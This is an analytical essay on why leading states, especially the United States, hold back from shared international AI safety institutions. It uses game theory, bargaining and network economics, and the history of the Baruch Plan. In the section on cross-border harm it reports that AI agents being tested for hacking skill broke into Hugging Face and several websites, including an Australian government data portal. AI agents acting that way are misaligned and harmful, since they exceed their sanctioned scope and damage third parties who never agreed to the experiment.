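# Why leading states resist shared AI safety institutions, and what has brought them in

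## What a shared AI safety institution would do, and who would control it

An AI safety institution is an international body that tests advanced AI systems, sets safety standards for them, checks that its members keep their promises, or passes on warnings when something goes wrong. Interest in such bodies centres on frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. A handful of companies build them, and the most advanced of these companies are American. That makes the United States the leading state in AI, with China as its closest rival. Middle powers such as Australia, Canada and Japan have money and influence but no developer that can match the leading companies. Most other states have much less money and influence.

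Frontier models affect all of these states, but very few have any say in how companies test them. A shared institution could give them that say if the leading state took part, but that state often has reasons to refuse, or to join only a body that it runs. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* argues that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa.

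### Four jobs

Testing means finding out what a model can do before an attacker or an unlucky user does. For example, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on an index of cyber skills and found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so outsiders can test it without the developer's permission. An international tester would also want to test closed models, which stay on their developers' servers, and to do so before release. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for pre-release testing. That would be a much smaller step than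 letting each other run the tests.

Standards are agreed answers to questions that each country would otherwise answer for itself, such as what counts as an AI incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash. If two governments define it differently, one will not report events that the other wants to know about. Aviation is a precedent. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues note in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that air safety began with local and national worries about particular carriers and grew into international frameworks for certifying aircraft and running airlines.

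Verification is checking by inspection or technical means that members do what they promised. The Just Security essay points to computing hardware as a natural target because inspectors can physically examine it. A state might declare how many advanced chips a data centre holds, and an inspector might then count them. This approach is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The essay concedes that the analogy is loose, because nuclear energy involves a well-defined set of processes and materials, while "AI" covers an enormous range of uses. Counting chips gives inspectors a rough upper limit on the size of model that someone could train at a site, but little information about how that model behaves.

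Incident warning asks the least of states among the four functions, and it is the only one for which the United States and China have agreed to build anything. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel between their governments for AI incidents. The publicly known terms do not specify what would trigger a call or who would answer it.

### Harm that crosses borders

Two cases from 2026 show why a purely national arrangement leaves people out. Both involve agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

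In July, AI agents that the US company OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site lets developers around the world share models and data.

In the other case, the victim was a foreign government. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into several websites, and The Straits Times lists an Australian government data portal among them. Australia has no frontier developer and no formal say over how an American company contains its agents.

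These events were minor compared with the harms that people in the field worry about most, such as help with biological weapons, and they are weak evidence of how likely those harms are. But they show that one company's experiment in one country can harm outsiders who never agreed to it. They also raise the problem of telling an accident from an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited in the same article, asked what would happen if an American agent got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, or the reverse. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

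### Why states do not simply build one

A public good is a benefit that nobody can keep from others and that one person can use without leaving less for anyone else. Blomquist and colleagues give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. They contrast these with ocean fish stocks, which are open to all but can be used up by one fleet, and with satellite networks, which many people can use at once but whose owner can lock people out. Protection from AI accidents is much like a stable climate. If careful testing in California prevents an attack on an Australian portal, Australia benefits whether or not it paid for the tests.

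This invites free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it. Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to run a serious testing programme. A programme costs its owner 3 units and gives each state a safety benefit worth 2 units. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
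| **A pays** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A does not pay** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B pays, A gets 1 by paying and 2 by not paying. If B does not pay, A gets −1 by paying and 0 by not paying. A therefore does better by not paying, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 0, when each could have had 1 if both had paid. This is a collective-action problem, in which all would gain from joint action but each has reasons not to do its part. Adding members does not help. With ten states, one programme is worth 20 units to the group, but its owner still pays 3 and gets back 2.

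There is an exception, in which one state is willing to supply the good alone and so sets the terms. If A's own programme is worth 4 units to A instead of 2, perhaps because A is large and has more to lose, A pays for it whatever B does. Economists call a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might supply AI safety in this way, by setting and enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests while they keep their technological advantages.

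The payoff table describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains exactly 1 unit by not contributing, whatever the other does. A penalty for outsiders or a reward only for members would make contributing the better choice if it were worth more than 1 unit. Applying either one requires verifying who contributed.

Some failures to cooperate have a different structure. Suppose safety is only as good as the weakest safeguards anywhere, so that a programme does nothing unless both states run one. Each state still pays 3 to take part, and each gets 6 if both do. Joint effort then leaves each with 3, a state that acts alone loses 3, and a state that does nothing gets 0. Neither wants to cheat on a partner that is doing its share, but each fears paying for a programme that the other doesn't match. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If A thinks B will take part with probability *p*,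 A expects 6*p* − 3 from joining, so it joins when *p* is above one half. Punishment is unnecessary here. Inspections that raise *p* above one half would be enough, and so would a warning channel that keeps one accident from destroying trust.

In a dispute over standards, both states want a common rule, but each prefers its own. Suppose a shared test standard is worth 3 to the state that wrote it and 1 to the state that adopts it, while two incompatible standards are worth nothing to either. Once the states agree on one standard, neither gains by leaving it, so the agreement needs very little enforcement. All of the conflict comes before the agreement, over whose standard to use. Useful remedies are compensation for the state that gives way, a fair voting rule, or mutual recognition, under which each state accepts the other's test results. A state that could manage tolerably well without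 an agreement has more bargaining power.

Which of these describes AI depends on what governments believe. A government that expects to gain by racing ahead, even at some risk to itself, is in a prisoner's dilemma with its rivals. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe the resulting pressure on competitors to deploy systems before testing them adequately. A government that mostly fears a catastrophe, its own or anyone else's, is closer to an assurance game, and threatening it with sanctions does not address that fear. The answer also depends on the institution's task. Paying for tests invites free riding, a hotline is largely an assurance problem, and defining incidents is a standards dispute.

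Blomquist and colleagues observe that some safety measures also advance capabilities, or need advanced capabilities to work. States may therefore keep such tools private to stay ahead, even where sharing them would make everyone safer. The protection may be a public good even though a state can withhold the tools that produce it.

### Six tests of control

People often propose a body that "no single state controls". The phrase needs a definition, because a state can control a body in ways that its founding treaty doesn't mention.

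| Test | The body fails if one state can... |
|---|---|
| Votes | carry decisions against the wishes of most members |
| Vetoes | block what nearly all the others want |
| Money | halt the work by withholding its contribution |
| Staff and location | choose the senior staff, or use its own laws and visas to hamper the headquarters |
| Access to the technology | decide which models, chips or data centres the body may examine |
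| Power to walk out | leave at little cost to itself and cripple the body by leaving |

These are matters of degree. Almost any state can leave almost any organisation, for example, but its threat to leave matters only if the other members fear its departure more than the state itself does.

An imaginary body has 100 members with one vote each, no vetoes, a cap on any member's share of the budget, and a headquarters in a neutral country. It passes the first test as well as any body could. Its members vote 99 to 1 to examine a new model before release, but the model is on servers in the state that voted no, and that state's government refuses to let the testers in. The body has passed a resolution but the examination never happens, so it fails the fifth test.

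Conversely, a body might give the leader 40% of the votes but have a treaty right to examine any model above a certain size. Followers might reasonably prefer this body to the first, even though its voting rule looks much worse.

Access depends on companies as well as governments, because companies own the models. The Just Security essay notes that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked for 2022. It also argues that international organisations are badly suited to involving private firms directly, and often hostile to it. Even if a government agreed to grant access, it might have to compel a developer to provide it.

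### Who holds the technology now

How much the access test matters depends on how far ahead the leader is. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. In its data, which run to the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January.

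Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, is an example of this lag. It scored 151.6 on the index, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4. Another American model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, had already scored 153.5 in November 2025, five months before Kimi's release.

Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. This conflicts less than it seems to with estimates in months, since a small percentage difference in scores can represent months of work. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro are only about 5% apart on Epoch's scale, and a percentage on this kind of index has no clear meaning. Months are the better unit for an institution because they show how long it would have to prepare before a capability spread.

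Epoch's estimate of seven months may understate China's lag. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) adds about two months, because Epoch counts from public release and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, November 2026) likewise says that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind. ChinaTalk also cites an estimate that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones. On past trends, that alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, is thought to close about half of that lead, though there is little evidence for that figure.

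The access problem therefore eases with time for an institution that the leader has shut out. Once an open-weight model matches what was recently the frontier, anyone can test it without Washington's permission, but by then anyone can also misuse it. Outsiders most need to know about the models still inside American companies, and they can test those only if the company grants access or a government compels it to.

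## Why a state with a lead holds back

The US government could remove much of the access problem by ordering American companies to give outside testers access. Whether it would want to depends first on what it expects to get if it refuses. Bargaining theorists call this a state's outside option, and the state leading in a technology usually has the best one.

### What the leader gets by staying out

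In *Ruling the World*, the political scientist Lloyd Gruber (2000) built a theory of international institutions around outside options. He asked why states stay in arrangements that serve them badly, and his answer was "go-it-alone power". Many of the states that benefit from an arrangement would keep benefiting if the others left, so the others can't restore the previous situation by leaving. Suppose a small country gets 10 from things as they are. Its larger neighbours then form a bloc, after which it gets 4 outside the bloc and 6 inside. It joins because 6 is more than 4, but it is still 4 worse off than before the bloc formed, so joining doesn't mean it gained. Gruber's cases were European monetary union and NAFTA, the North American trade agreement.

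Gruber wanted to know why the losers stay in, but the same power also lets a strong state refuse to join. A small model shows when a strong state would refuse. Let *B* be the value of winning the race for advanced AI, and *q* the leader's chance of winning it alone. Inside a shared institution, the leader gets a share *s* of the prize. Either way, a disaster could destroy the prize and inflict a further loss *L* on the leader. The risk of disaster is *r_a* if the leader stays out and *r_i* if it joins.

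Staying out is then worth (1 − *r_a*)*qB* − *r_a L* to the leader, and joining is worth (1 − *r_i*)*sB* − *r_i L*. Joining is at least as good when

(*r_a* − *r_i*)*L* ≥ *B*[(1 − *r_a*)*q* − (1 − *r_i*)*s*].

The left side is the expected damage the institution prevents, and the right side is the part of the prize the leader expects to give up. The cases below use invented numbers. The prize is worth 100, the leader's share is one half if it joins, and the risk of disaster is 10% if it goes alone and 5% if it joins.

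| Case | Damage prevented | Prize given up | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 500, *q* = 0.8 | 25 | 24.5 | joins, barely |
| *L* = 200, *q* = 0.8 | 10 | 24.5 | refuses |
| *L* = 500, *q* = 0.5 | 25 | −2.5 | joins easily |

The negative figure means that a leader with only an even chance of winning alone expects more of the prize inside than outside.

In the first case, a small change in the leader's estimates reverses its decision. The leader refuses if it puts the loss at 480 instead of 500, or its chance of winning at 81% instead of 80%. Nobody can estimate either figure that precisely, so two officials who have read the same intelligence could reach opposite conclusions. The followers can also change the result by offering better terms; in the second case, the leader joins once its share reaches about 65%.

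In the model, the leader chooses once, but a real government can wait a year and see whether its lead holds. The model also treats the state as a single decision-maker, which leaves out companies that expect to collect much of the prize and can lobby the officials who would negotiate. Finally, it treats the fall in risk from 10% to 5% as fixed, though that fall depends largely on what other states do. If the closest rival doesn't join, the leader might give up half of the prize and get almost no extra safety.

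That last omission also limits go-it-alone power. A trade bloc can be worth having even if some neighbours stay out, but a safety institution may not be worth having without the second most advanced AI state. Rosecrance's *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?* credits Gruber with new insights into why states join institutions when balance-of-power reasoning suggests that they should not. But it disagrees with his explanation of why balancing, in which weaker states combine against a strong one, had declined while institutions multiplied. The disagreement matters here because excluded states could still balance against the leader. If they pooled their money and chips, they would lower *q* and make the leader's outside option worth less.

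### Why the larger network prefers not to connect

So far *q* has been fixed, but joining can itself reduce a leader's chance of winning if it gives rivals a share of something that made the leader attractive. Economists worked this out for networks, where the issue is interoperability, the ability of separately run systems to work together.

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modelled products that become more useful as more people use them, such as telephones. They found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility even where it would make society better off. Firms with small networks tend to favour it, in some cases even where it would make society worse off.

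If two separate telephone networks have 60 and 40 users and charge the same prices, a new customer will prefer the larger one because it lets them call more people. Once the networks connect, customers of either can reach all 100 users. Everyone can call more people than before, but the larger network has lost its best selling point, which was that its customers could reach 20 more people.

Connection can also be partial. Crémer, Rey and Tirole (2000), in *Connectivity in the Commercial Internet*, extended the model to internet backbones, the long-distance networks that carry traffic between service providers. They define a customer's reach as the number of users on the same network plus a fraction of those on the other, with a higher fraction for a better link. If that fraction were one half, the two telephone networks would offer reaches of 80 and 70, an advantage of 10. Both sides must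 invest in the link, so the side that wants the link least sets its quality.

A worse link affects the larger backbone in two ways. It puts some people off joining either backbone, which hurts both owners, but it also makes the smaller backbone less attractive by comparison, which helps the larger one. The formula of Crémer and colleagues gives an illustrative comparison of the two effects. Suppose there are as many potential new customers as existing ones, the link costs nothing, and customers' willingness to pay depends fairly strongly on reach (*v* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.5 in their notation). If existing customers are split 60–40 and the link is perfect, each backbone signs up half of the new customers. With no link, the larger one signs up about 52% and the smaller one 12%. The larger backbone comes out slightly ahead, even though the remaining 36% stay offline.

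If the split is 55–45 instead, the larger backbone would sign up only 42% without the link, so it keeps the link. In general, a backbone connects willingly only while its lead is small.

In AI testing, the closest match is a certificate showing that a model has passed a set of safety tests. Suppose regulators covering 60% of the world's AI market accept an American certificate and regulators covering the other 40% accept a different one. A developer that can afford only one round of testing will choose the American tests, which gives American testers more business and more influence over what counts as safe. If the two groups of regulators recognise each other's certificates, either certificate gives access to the whole market, and the American testers lose that advantage.

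However, a follower doesn't always need the leader's agreement. Katz and Shapiro distinguish a common standard, which any participant can veto, from an adapter, which one firm can build alone. In the 1960s Honeywell wrote a program that let its computers run software written for IBM machines. A middle power could do something similar by copying the published American test methods and incident forms, and developers that already used them would have little trouble complying. An adapter can't replace tester access, because a copied test suite is useless without the model.

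In the backbone model, a leader may also cut off one rival while staying connected to everyone else. Crémer and colleagues found that with four backbones of equal size, none gains by degrading its links. If two merge, the new firm, with half the market, still doesn't gain by degrading its links to both others at once, but it may gain by degrading its links to just one. A United States that tests models jointly with allies and excludes China would fit this pattern, though fear of espionage would produce the same policy and may well explain it better.

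The case behind that research was the merger of WorldCom and MCI, which each owned one of the four largest backbones. American and European competition authorities feared that the merged company would degrade its links, and the two companies had to sell about half of their combined internet business before they could merge. The three economists disclosed that they had advised GTE, a competing backbone, on the case.

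Other economists doubted that the danger was real. Economides (2005), writing on the same backbone market, argued that public protocols, easy entry and very fast growth made degrading a link very unlikely to be profitable. He added that service providers and large websites often connect through more than one network, so they can route around a bad link. Crémer and colleagues had concluded nearly the opposite about such multiple connections, arguing that a dominant backbone loses less by cutting a link if many existing customers already have a second connection. Liebowitz and Margolis went further than Economides and argued that ordinary ownership and contracts can deal with many of the effects that other economists treat as market failures. Farrell and Klemperer, who surveyed the field, nonetheless concluded that dominant firms often profit more from incompatibility and that firms probably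 seek it too often.

Even if the economists agreed on this, the analogy with AI would be loose. A telephone company that refuses to connect loses some sales but nobody gets hurt, whereas a government that refuses to share incident reports may suffer the next incident itself. Holding two safety certificates is also easier than belonging to two rival telephone systems, since much of the testing would overlap. Finally, competition authorities can force a firm to make a sale, as they did with MCI, but no authority has that kind of power over the United States.

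### When a rival gains more

A leader might accept some loss of advantage if the institution made it safer overall, but the realist political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states often can't think this way. Realists hold that anarchy, the lack of any authority above states, shapes most of what governments do. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), Grieco argued that the liberal theorists of his day misunderstood anarchy by treating it as a problem of enforcement, in which states would cooperate if only they could stop each other from cheating. He replied that anarchy also means that nothing guarantees a state against attack. A government must therefore worry even about a partner that keeps every promise, if that partner gains more from the deal and could later use the difference against it.

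In Grieco's formula, a state values a deal at *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is its own payoff, *W* is its partner's, and *k* measures how much the gap between them bothers it. Suppose a joint testing programme has a payoff of 3 for the leader and 5 for its rival. The leader values the programme at 3 if *k* = 0 and at 3 − 2 = 1 if *k* = 1, so it joins in both cases. If *k* = 2, it values the programme at 3 − 4 = −1 and refuses, even though both states would have benefited. *k* might be near zero when the partner is a close ally and much higher when it is a military rival.

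AI safety cooperation could easily produce unequal gains of this kind. If both sides teach each other their best testing methods, the side with worse methods learns more. Cooperation in one field can also shift the balance in another. An Open University course on international relations gives the example of the United States and China, either of which might give up gains in trade because it fears that the other's security position would improve.

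Duncan Snidal objected that relative gains matter less as the number of states rises. If the leader turns down the 3–5 deal and the rival makes a similar deal with a third state, the rival still gets its 5. The leader gets 0 and is 5 behind its rival, when joining would have left it only 2 behind, and it falls behind the third state too. Refusing does close the gap when there are only two states, but when there are many, a state that refuses to cooperate often loses ground to all the states that do.

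In Robert Powell's 1991 model, by contrast, states ultimately care only about their own gains, and a gap in gains matters only if the other side could profitably use it to attack. Cooperation breaks down when the expected losses from war are low enough to make attacking tempting, but the same states can accept unequal gains when those losses are too high. If Powell is right, *k* is not a fixed trait of governments, and it should fall when the stronger side has less to gain by force.

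Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated this in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and that Powell's model, though constructive, missed other reasons for states to care about gaps. Snidal offered a further proof that his result did not depend on the disputed assumptions, and Powell defended his own choice of assumptions.

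Miller (2024) thinks the usual choice between "absolute" and "relative" gains misleads students, because the division of any good is relative. In his example, if India and China both accept the status quo in a dispute, China keeps what it has and India gets less than it wants, even if goodwill follows.

For AI, Snidal's argument is strongest among the middle powers, because there are many of them and one that refuses to share test results with its neighbours mostly hurts itself. The argument is weakest when only two states are involved, and there are really only two at the frontier. Powell's point seems more useful there, because it concerns whether either side could turn a few months' advantage in AI into a decisive military one, rather than how unequal the gains are. Governments don't know whether that is possible, and those that think it is have a reason to refuse terms they would accept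 in almost any other field.

### Promises that outlast the lead

Even if both sides accept today's division of the gains, the leader has to ask whether the terms will hold once its lead is gone. James Fearon set out this commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Powell developed it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). No court can hold states to a bargain. If power shifts, the state that gained it can demand new terms, and a state that expects to weaken knows this when it signs.

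A two-period example shows the difficulty, with 100 units to divide in each period. A leader that stays out gets 70 each time, or 140 in all. The followers offer it 80 in each period, or 160, if it joins and shares its methods. Even if everyone is sincere when they sign, by the second period the followers will have learned those methods and will be strong enough to cut the leader's share to 50. The leader should therefore expect 80 + 50 = 130 from joining, which is less than the 140 it gets by staying out, so it refuses.

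The followers can fix this by giving the leader more in the first period. If they give it 90 or more, it gets at least 140 overall and has no reason to refuse. But if the shift in power is larger and the leader would keep only 30 in the second period, even all 100 units in the first would leave it with 130, short of the 140 it needs. Powell's core argument is that bargaining fails when power shifts by more than the other side can compensate for beforehand.

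Fearon also discussed bargains over things that are themselves sources of power, such as strategic territory, where giving up some land makes the rest harder to defend. Advanced AI could be similar. An institution that only passes on incident reports transfers very little power, so the leader has little to fear from joining. One that spreads training methods, or gives followers access to the leader's best models, could speed up the shift in power that worries the leader.

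Followers have reasons for caution too. If one state wins the race outright, it may no longer need anyone's cooperation, and its earlier promises to share the benefits would be hard to enforce. A leader that expects to win therefore can't easily reassure them. A leader that expects to decline, however, may want rules in place while it can still write them. John Ikenberry, probably the best-known critic on this point, argues that strong states can bind themselves through institutions, which would make their promises more credible than Fearon's argument implies.

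### Inspection and secrets

Verification would let each side watch the other for signs of cheating, but it may not solve the commitment problem. Inspectors who can see enough to check a promise may also see secrets worth stealing, and the leading state has more of them.

Identical inspection rights can therefore lead to very different losses for the leader and the follower. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something leaks from each inspection programme. The leader would lose 10 units from a leak, because others want to copy its training methods, while the follower would lose 2. The expected loss is 1 unit for the leader and 0.2 for the follower. In the first case of the joining model, the leader was better off inside by only 0.5, so inspection alone would be enough to keep it out, even if neither state changed its view of the risk of disaster or the value of the prize.

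How much a leading state stands to lose from inspection depends on what inspectors examine. Counting the chips in a data centre reveals little about how a company trains its models. Testing a model reveals more, because a tester who can ask it enough questions could use the answers to train another model, a technique called distillation. Access to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would let a thief copy the whole model. Unfortunately, methods that reveal less also tend to provide weaker evidence about whether a model is safe.

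Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman made a general version of this argument in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An arms agreement needs enough transparency to show that neither side is cheating, but too much exposes the inspected state to attack. When no level of inspection is both sufficient and safe, states keep arming even though both would prefer not to.

Their argument also shows why the leader does not always have the most to lose. One of their cases was Iraq, a weak state with reason to fear that inspections would help an enemy attack it. A follower in AI might similarly want to hide how far behind it is, or where it keeps its few good chips. The leader also benefits from inspections of its rival, which give it a better idea of how long its lead will last. The claim that inspection harms the leader more therefore holds best when the main danger is copying, because a weaker state that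 mainly fears attack may be the one that refuses.

A government can always say it is protecting secrets when it dislikes outside scrutiny for other reasons, such as pressure from its own companies. Other states have no good way to check this, because checking would require access to the secrets.

### When one large state pays for everyone

All of these mechanisms encourage a leader to stay out, but its size can encourage it to join. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if one member is willing to pay for a public good alone.

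Suppose a programme that finds dangerous flaws in AI systems costs 6 units and produces benefits worth 20 to the world. A leading state that receives 40% of those benefits gets 8, so it will fund the programme even if no other state contributes. If ten smaller states share the other 60% equally, each gets 1.2, so none of them would fund the programme alone. If the leader cancelled the programme to punish them for free riding, it would lose its own net gain of 2.

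The leader will probably fund too little, though. Suppose a second programme would add 14 units of benefit, a third 10 and a fourth 5, and each would cost 6. The world as a whole would benefit most from three programmes. But the leader's 40% share of the second is only 5.6, less than the cost, so it stops after one. The small states contribute nothing because the first programme has already given them the most valuable part of the benefit for free. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

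In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Olson and Richard Zeckhauser looked for this pattern in NATO and found that larger members spent a larger share of their national income on defence than smaller ones. That fits the theory, since American weapons that deter an attack also protect Luxembourg. But the finding doesn't prove the theory, because the United States also had commitments outside Europe that Luxembourg did not share.

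In the 1970s and 1980s, some scholars extended this reasoning into a broad claim that the world economy needs a single dominant state to stay open and stable. Snidal attacked that claim in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985). A dominant state strong enough to supply a good alone may also be strong enough to make others pay for it, in which case its role looks more coercive than generous. Many of the goods were not really public, since the dominant state could exclude others from them. He also showed that a few medium-sized states could cooperate where the theory required a single large one. John Conybeare similarly argued that a dominant state may have the greatest incentive to exploit weaker ones. Joanne Gowa replied that concern for its reputation could restrain it.

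Snidal's objections matter a great deal for AI, because a leader that can withhold its testing tools can also share them only with governments that follow its policies on other matters. Even a generous leader can supply safety without sharing control. A single programme under American law may give the leader most of the protection it wants, leaving it less reason to join a body in which other states have votes.

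### Agreeing to cooperate and fighting over terms

Even after a leading state decides that joining is worthwhile, agreeing on the terms may be the hardest part of the negotiation. Stephen Krasner made this argument in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), which examined how states had handled issues such as the allocation of radio frequencies. He pointed out that there are often many good outcomes and that states disagree about which one to choose, whereas much writing on cooperation had asked how states could avoid outcomes that are bad for everyone. He described this as life on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

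The joining model can show how wide that frontier might be. In its second case, where a disaster costs the leader 200, the leader joins only if it gets at least 65% of the prize. Suppose a disaster would also cost the followers 200, and they win the prize whenever the leader doesn't. If the leader stays out, the followers can expect 18 from the prize minus 20 from disasters, or −2. If the leader joins, they do better with any share above about 8%. So any split that gives the leader between 65% and 92% is better for both sides than no deal. The two ends of that range differ by about 25 units, and appealing to the common interest can't settle who should get them.

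A leading state can sincerely want an agreement and still use its power to shape the terms. Krasner described how strong states use power to decide who takes part in the negotiation, to set the rules, or to change what the others get if they refuse. The last is close to Gruber's go-it-alone power. In an AI negotiation, the leader might invite only its allies, publish its own test standard before talks begin, or threaten to restrict chip exports to states that choose a different one.

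Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, found that durable agreements can make this fight worse. He agreed with earlier theorists that states keep their promises more readily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because cheating would put more future benefits at risk. But a long future also makes it more worthwhile to hold out for good terms. In the standards dispute, a shared standard is worth 3 a year to the state that wrote it and 1 a year to the state that adopts it. Suppose one side can get its own standard accepted by holding out for five years. If the agreement would end six years from today, that side gets 3 by holding out and 6 by giving way at once, so it gives way. If the agreement would end 20 years from today, it gets 45 by holding out and 20 by giving way, so it holds out.

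Both sides can make the same calculation, leaving everyone without a standard for years. Negotiators tend to want permanent rules because they would be easier to enforce once agreed. A shorter agreement with a fixed date for renegotiation leaves less to fight over, and a leader unsure how long its lead will last may find it easier to sign.

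## Nuclear energy: the Baruch Plan and the International Atomic Energy Agency

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority and eventually to give up its bombs. The Soviet Union would not accept the terms, and in August 1949 it tested its own bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 with a much smaller role than the authority proposed in 1946. People who want an international AI safety institution often take the IAEA as their model, but the failure of 1946 is probably better evidence of how a leading state behaves.

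### How the United States came to make the offer

The first proposals for international control of nuclear technology came before anyone had a working bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the American project and negotiate joint control of the technology. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, recount that Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but he had mainly made the president think he might be a security risk.

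In September 1944, two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that other countries could catch up within four years. They wanted to share the science with everyone, keep manufacturing and military details secret, and have an international organisation carry out inspections. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Bush turned these ideas into a plan with three stages. A United Nations agency would first spread scientific information. Inspectors would then begin work while countries gradually exchanged details of their raw materials and plants. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only in the last stage.

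Secretary of State James Byrnes adopted a modified version after he realised that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. In Moscow that December, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Byrnes had left key passages about the stages out of the American proposal. This upset President Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back. So American officials disagreed about the order of the stages before the two governments began to argue about it.

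The most detailed American plan came in March 1946 from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. Their consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, assumed inspections alone would not be enough. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and other bomb materials from the mine onwards and carry out every activity with a military use. States could still run power stations and civilian research under the authority's licences and inspections.

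The consultants also wanted the authority's reactors and plants spread across countries in a "strategic balance", in case the authority collapsed. Suppose it had ten plants, eight of them in one country. That country's government could seize eight and leave two for everyone else, so it would have a good reason to walk out. If no country had more than one or two plants, a country would gain much less by walking out.

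Under the plan, the authority was to supply national power stations with "denatured" material, treated so that nobody could make a bomb from it. This is impossible, though many people at the time believed otherwise. The line between the safe work left to states and the dangerous work given to the authority was therefore less secure than the planners thought.

### Baruch's version and Gromyko's reply

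Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. He also gave Baruch the power to make policy, and soon regretted the appointment. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report and rewrote important parts of it.

Baruch told the commission on 14 June 1946, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan that began with disarmament.

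| | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|
| **Opening step** | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
| **American bombs** | The United States gives them up last | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| **Materials** | The authority owns dangerous activities and licenses or inspects the rest | No international control of raw materials |
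| **Punishment** | Swift and certain, possibly including atomic attack | Each country punishes violations under its own laws |
| **Security Council veto** | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept for atomic matters |

Baruch had also moved most mining and refining from the authority to private companies. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he made his changes to look like the author of the plan, to limit the damage to the United States if the Soviets broke their word, and perhaps to protect private business.

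For the first few months the Americans concentrated on the veto, which allows any permanent member of the Security Council to block a decision. Baruch argued that a country that broke the rules could use the veto to escape punishment. Several prominent Americans, including Acheson himself, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace, thought he was fighting over the wrong issue. Wallace pointed out that if a country violated the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they liked, including by declaring war, regardless of the voting rules. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

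In December 1946 the commission voted ten to none for the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Everyone understood the Soviet abstention as a veto, since the plan was mainly meant to restrain the Soviet Union and would be useless if the Soviets refused to admit inspectors.

### Who would go first

The dispute over the order of steps was harder to settle than the one over voting. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would begin by revealing its uranium and its progress towards a bomb, while the United States would reveal nothing comparable at that point. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could learn what it wanted and then abandon the process with little to lose. Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium. He said the United States was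 asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

Each government proposed an order in which the other took the first big risk. An example with invented numbers shows how much the order matters. Suppose each side gains 10 units if the whole process is completed, and the Soviets lose 4 if they submit to the survey and the Americans then withdraw. The Soviets should agree only if they think the chance that the Americans will complete the process is above about 29%, where the expected gain (10 × 0.29) roughly equals the expected loss (4 × 0.71). Suppose that under Gromyko's order, the United States would lose 20 if it destroyed its bombs and the Soviets then built some in secret. The Americans should agree only if they think the chance that the Soviets will comply is above two-thirds.

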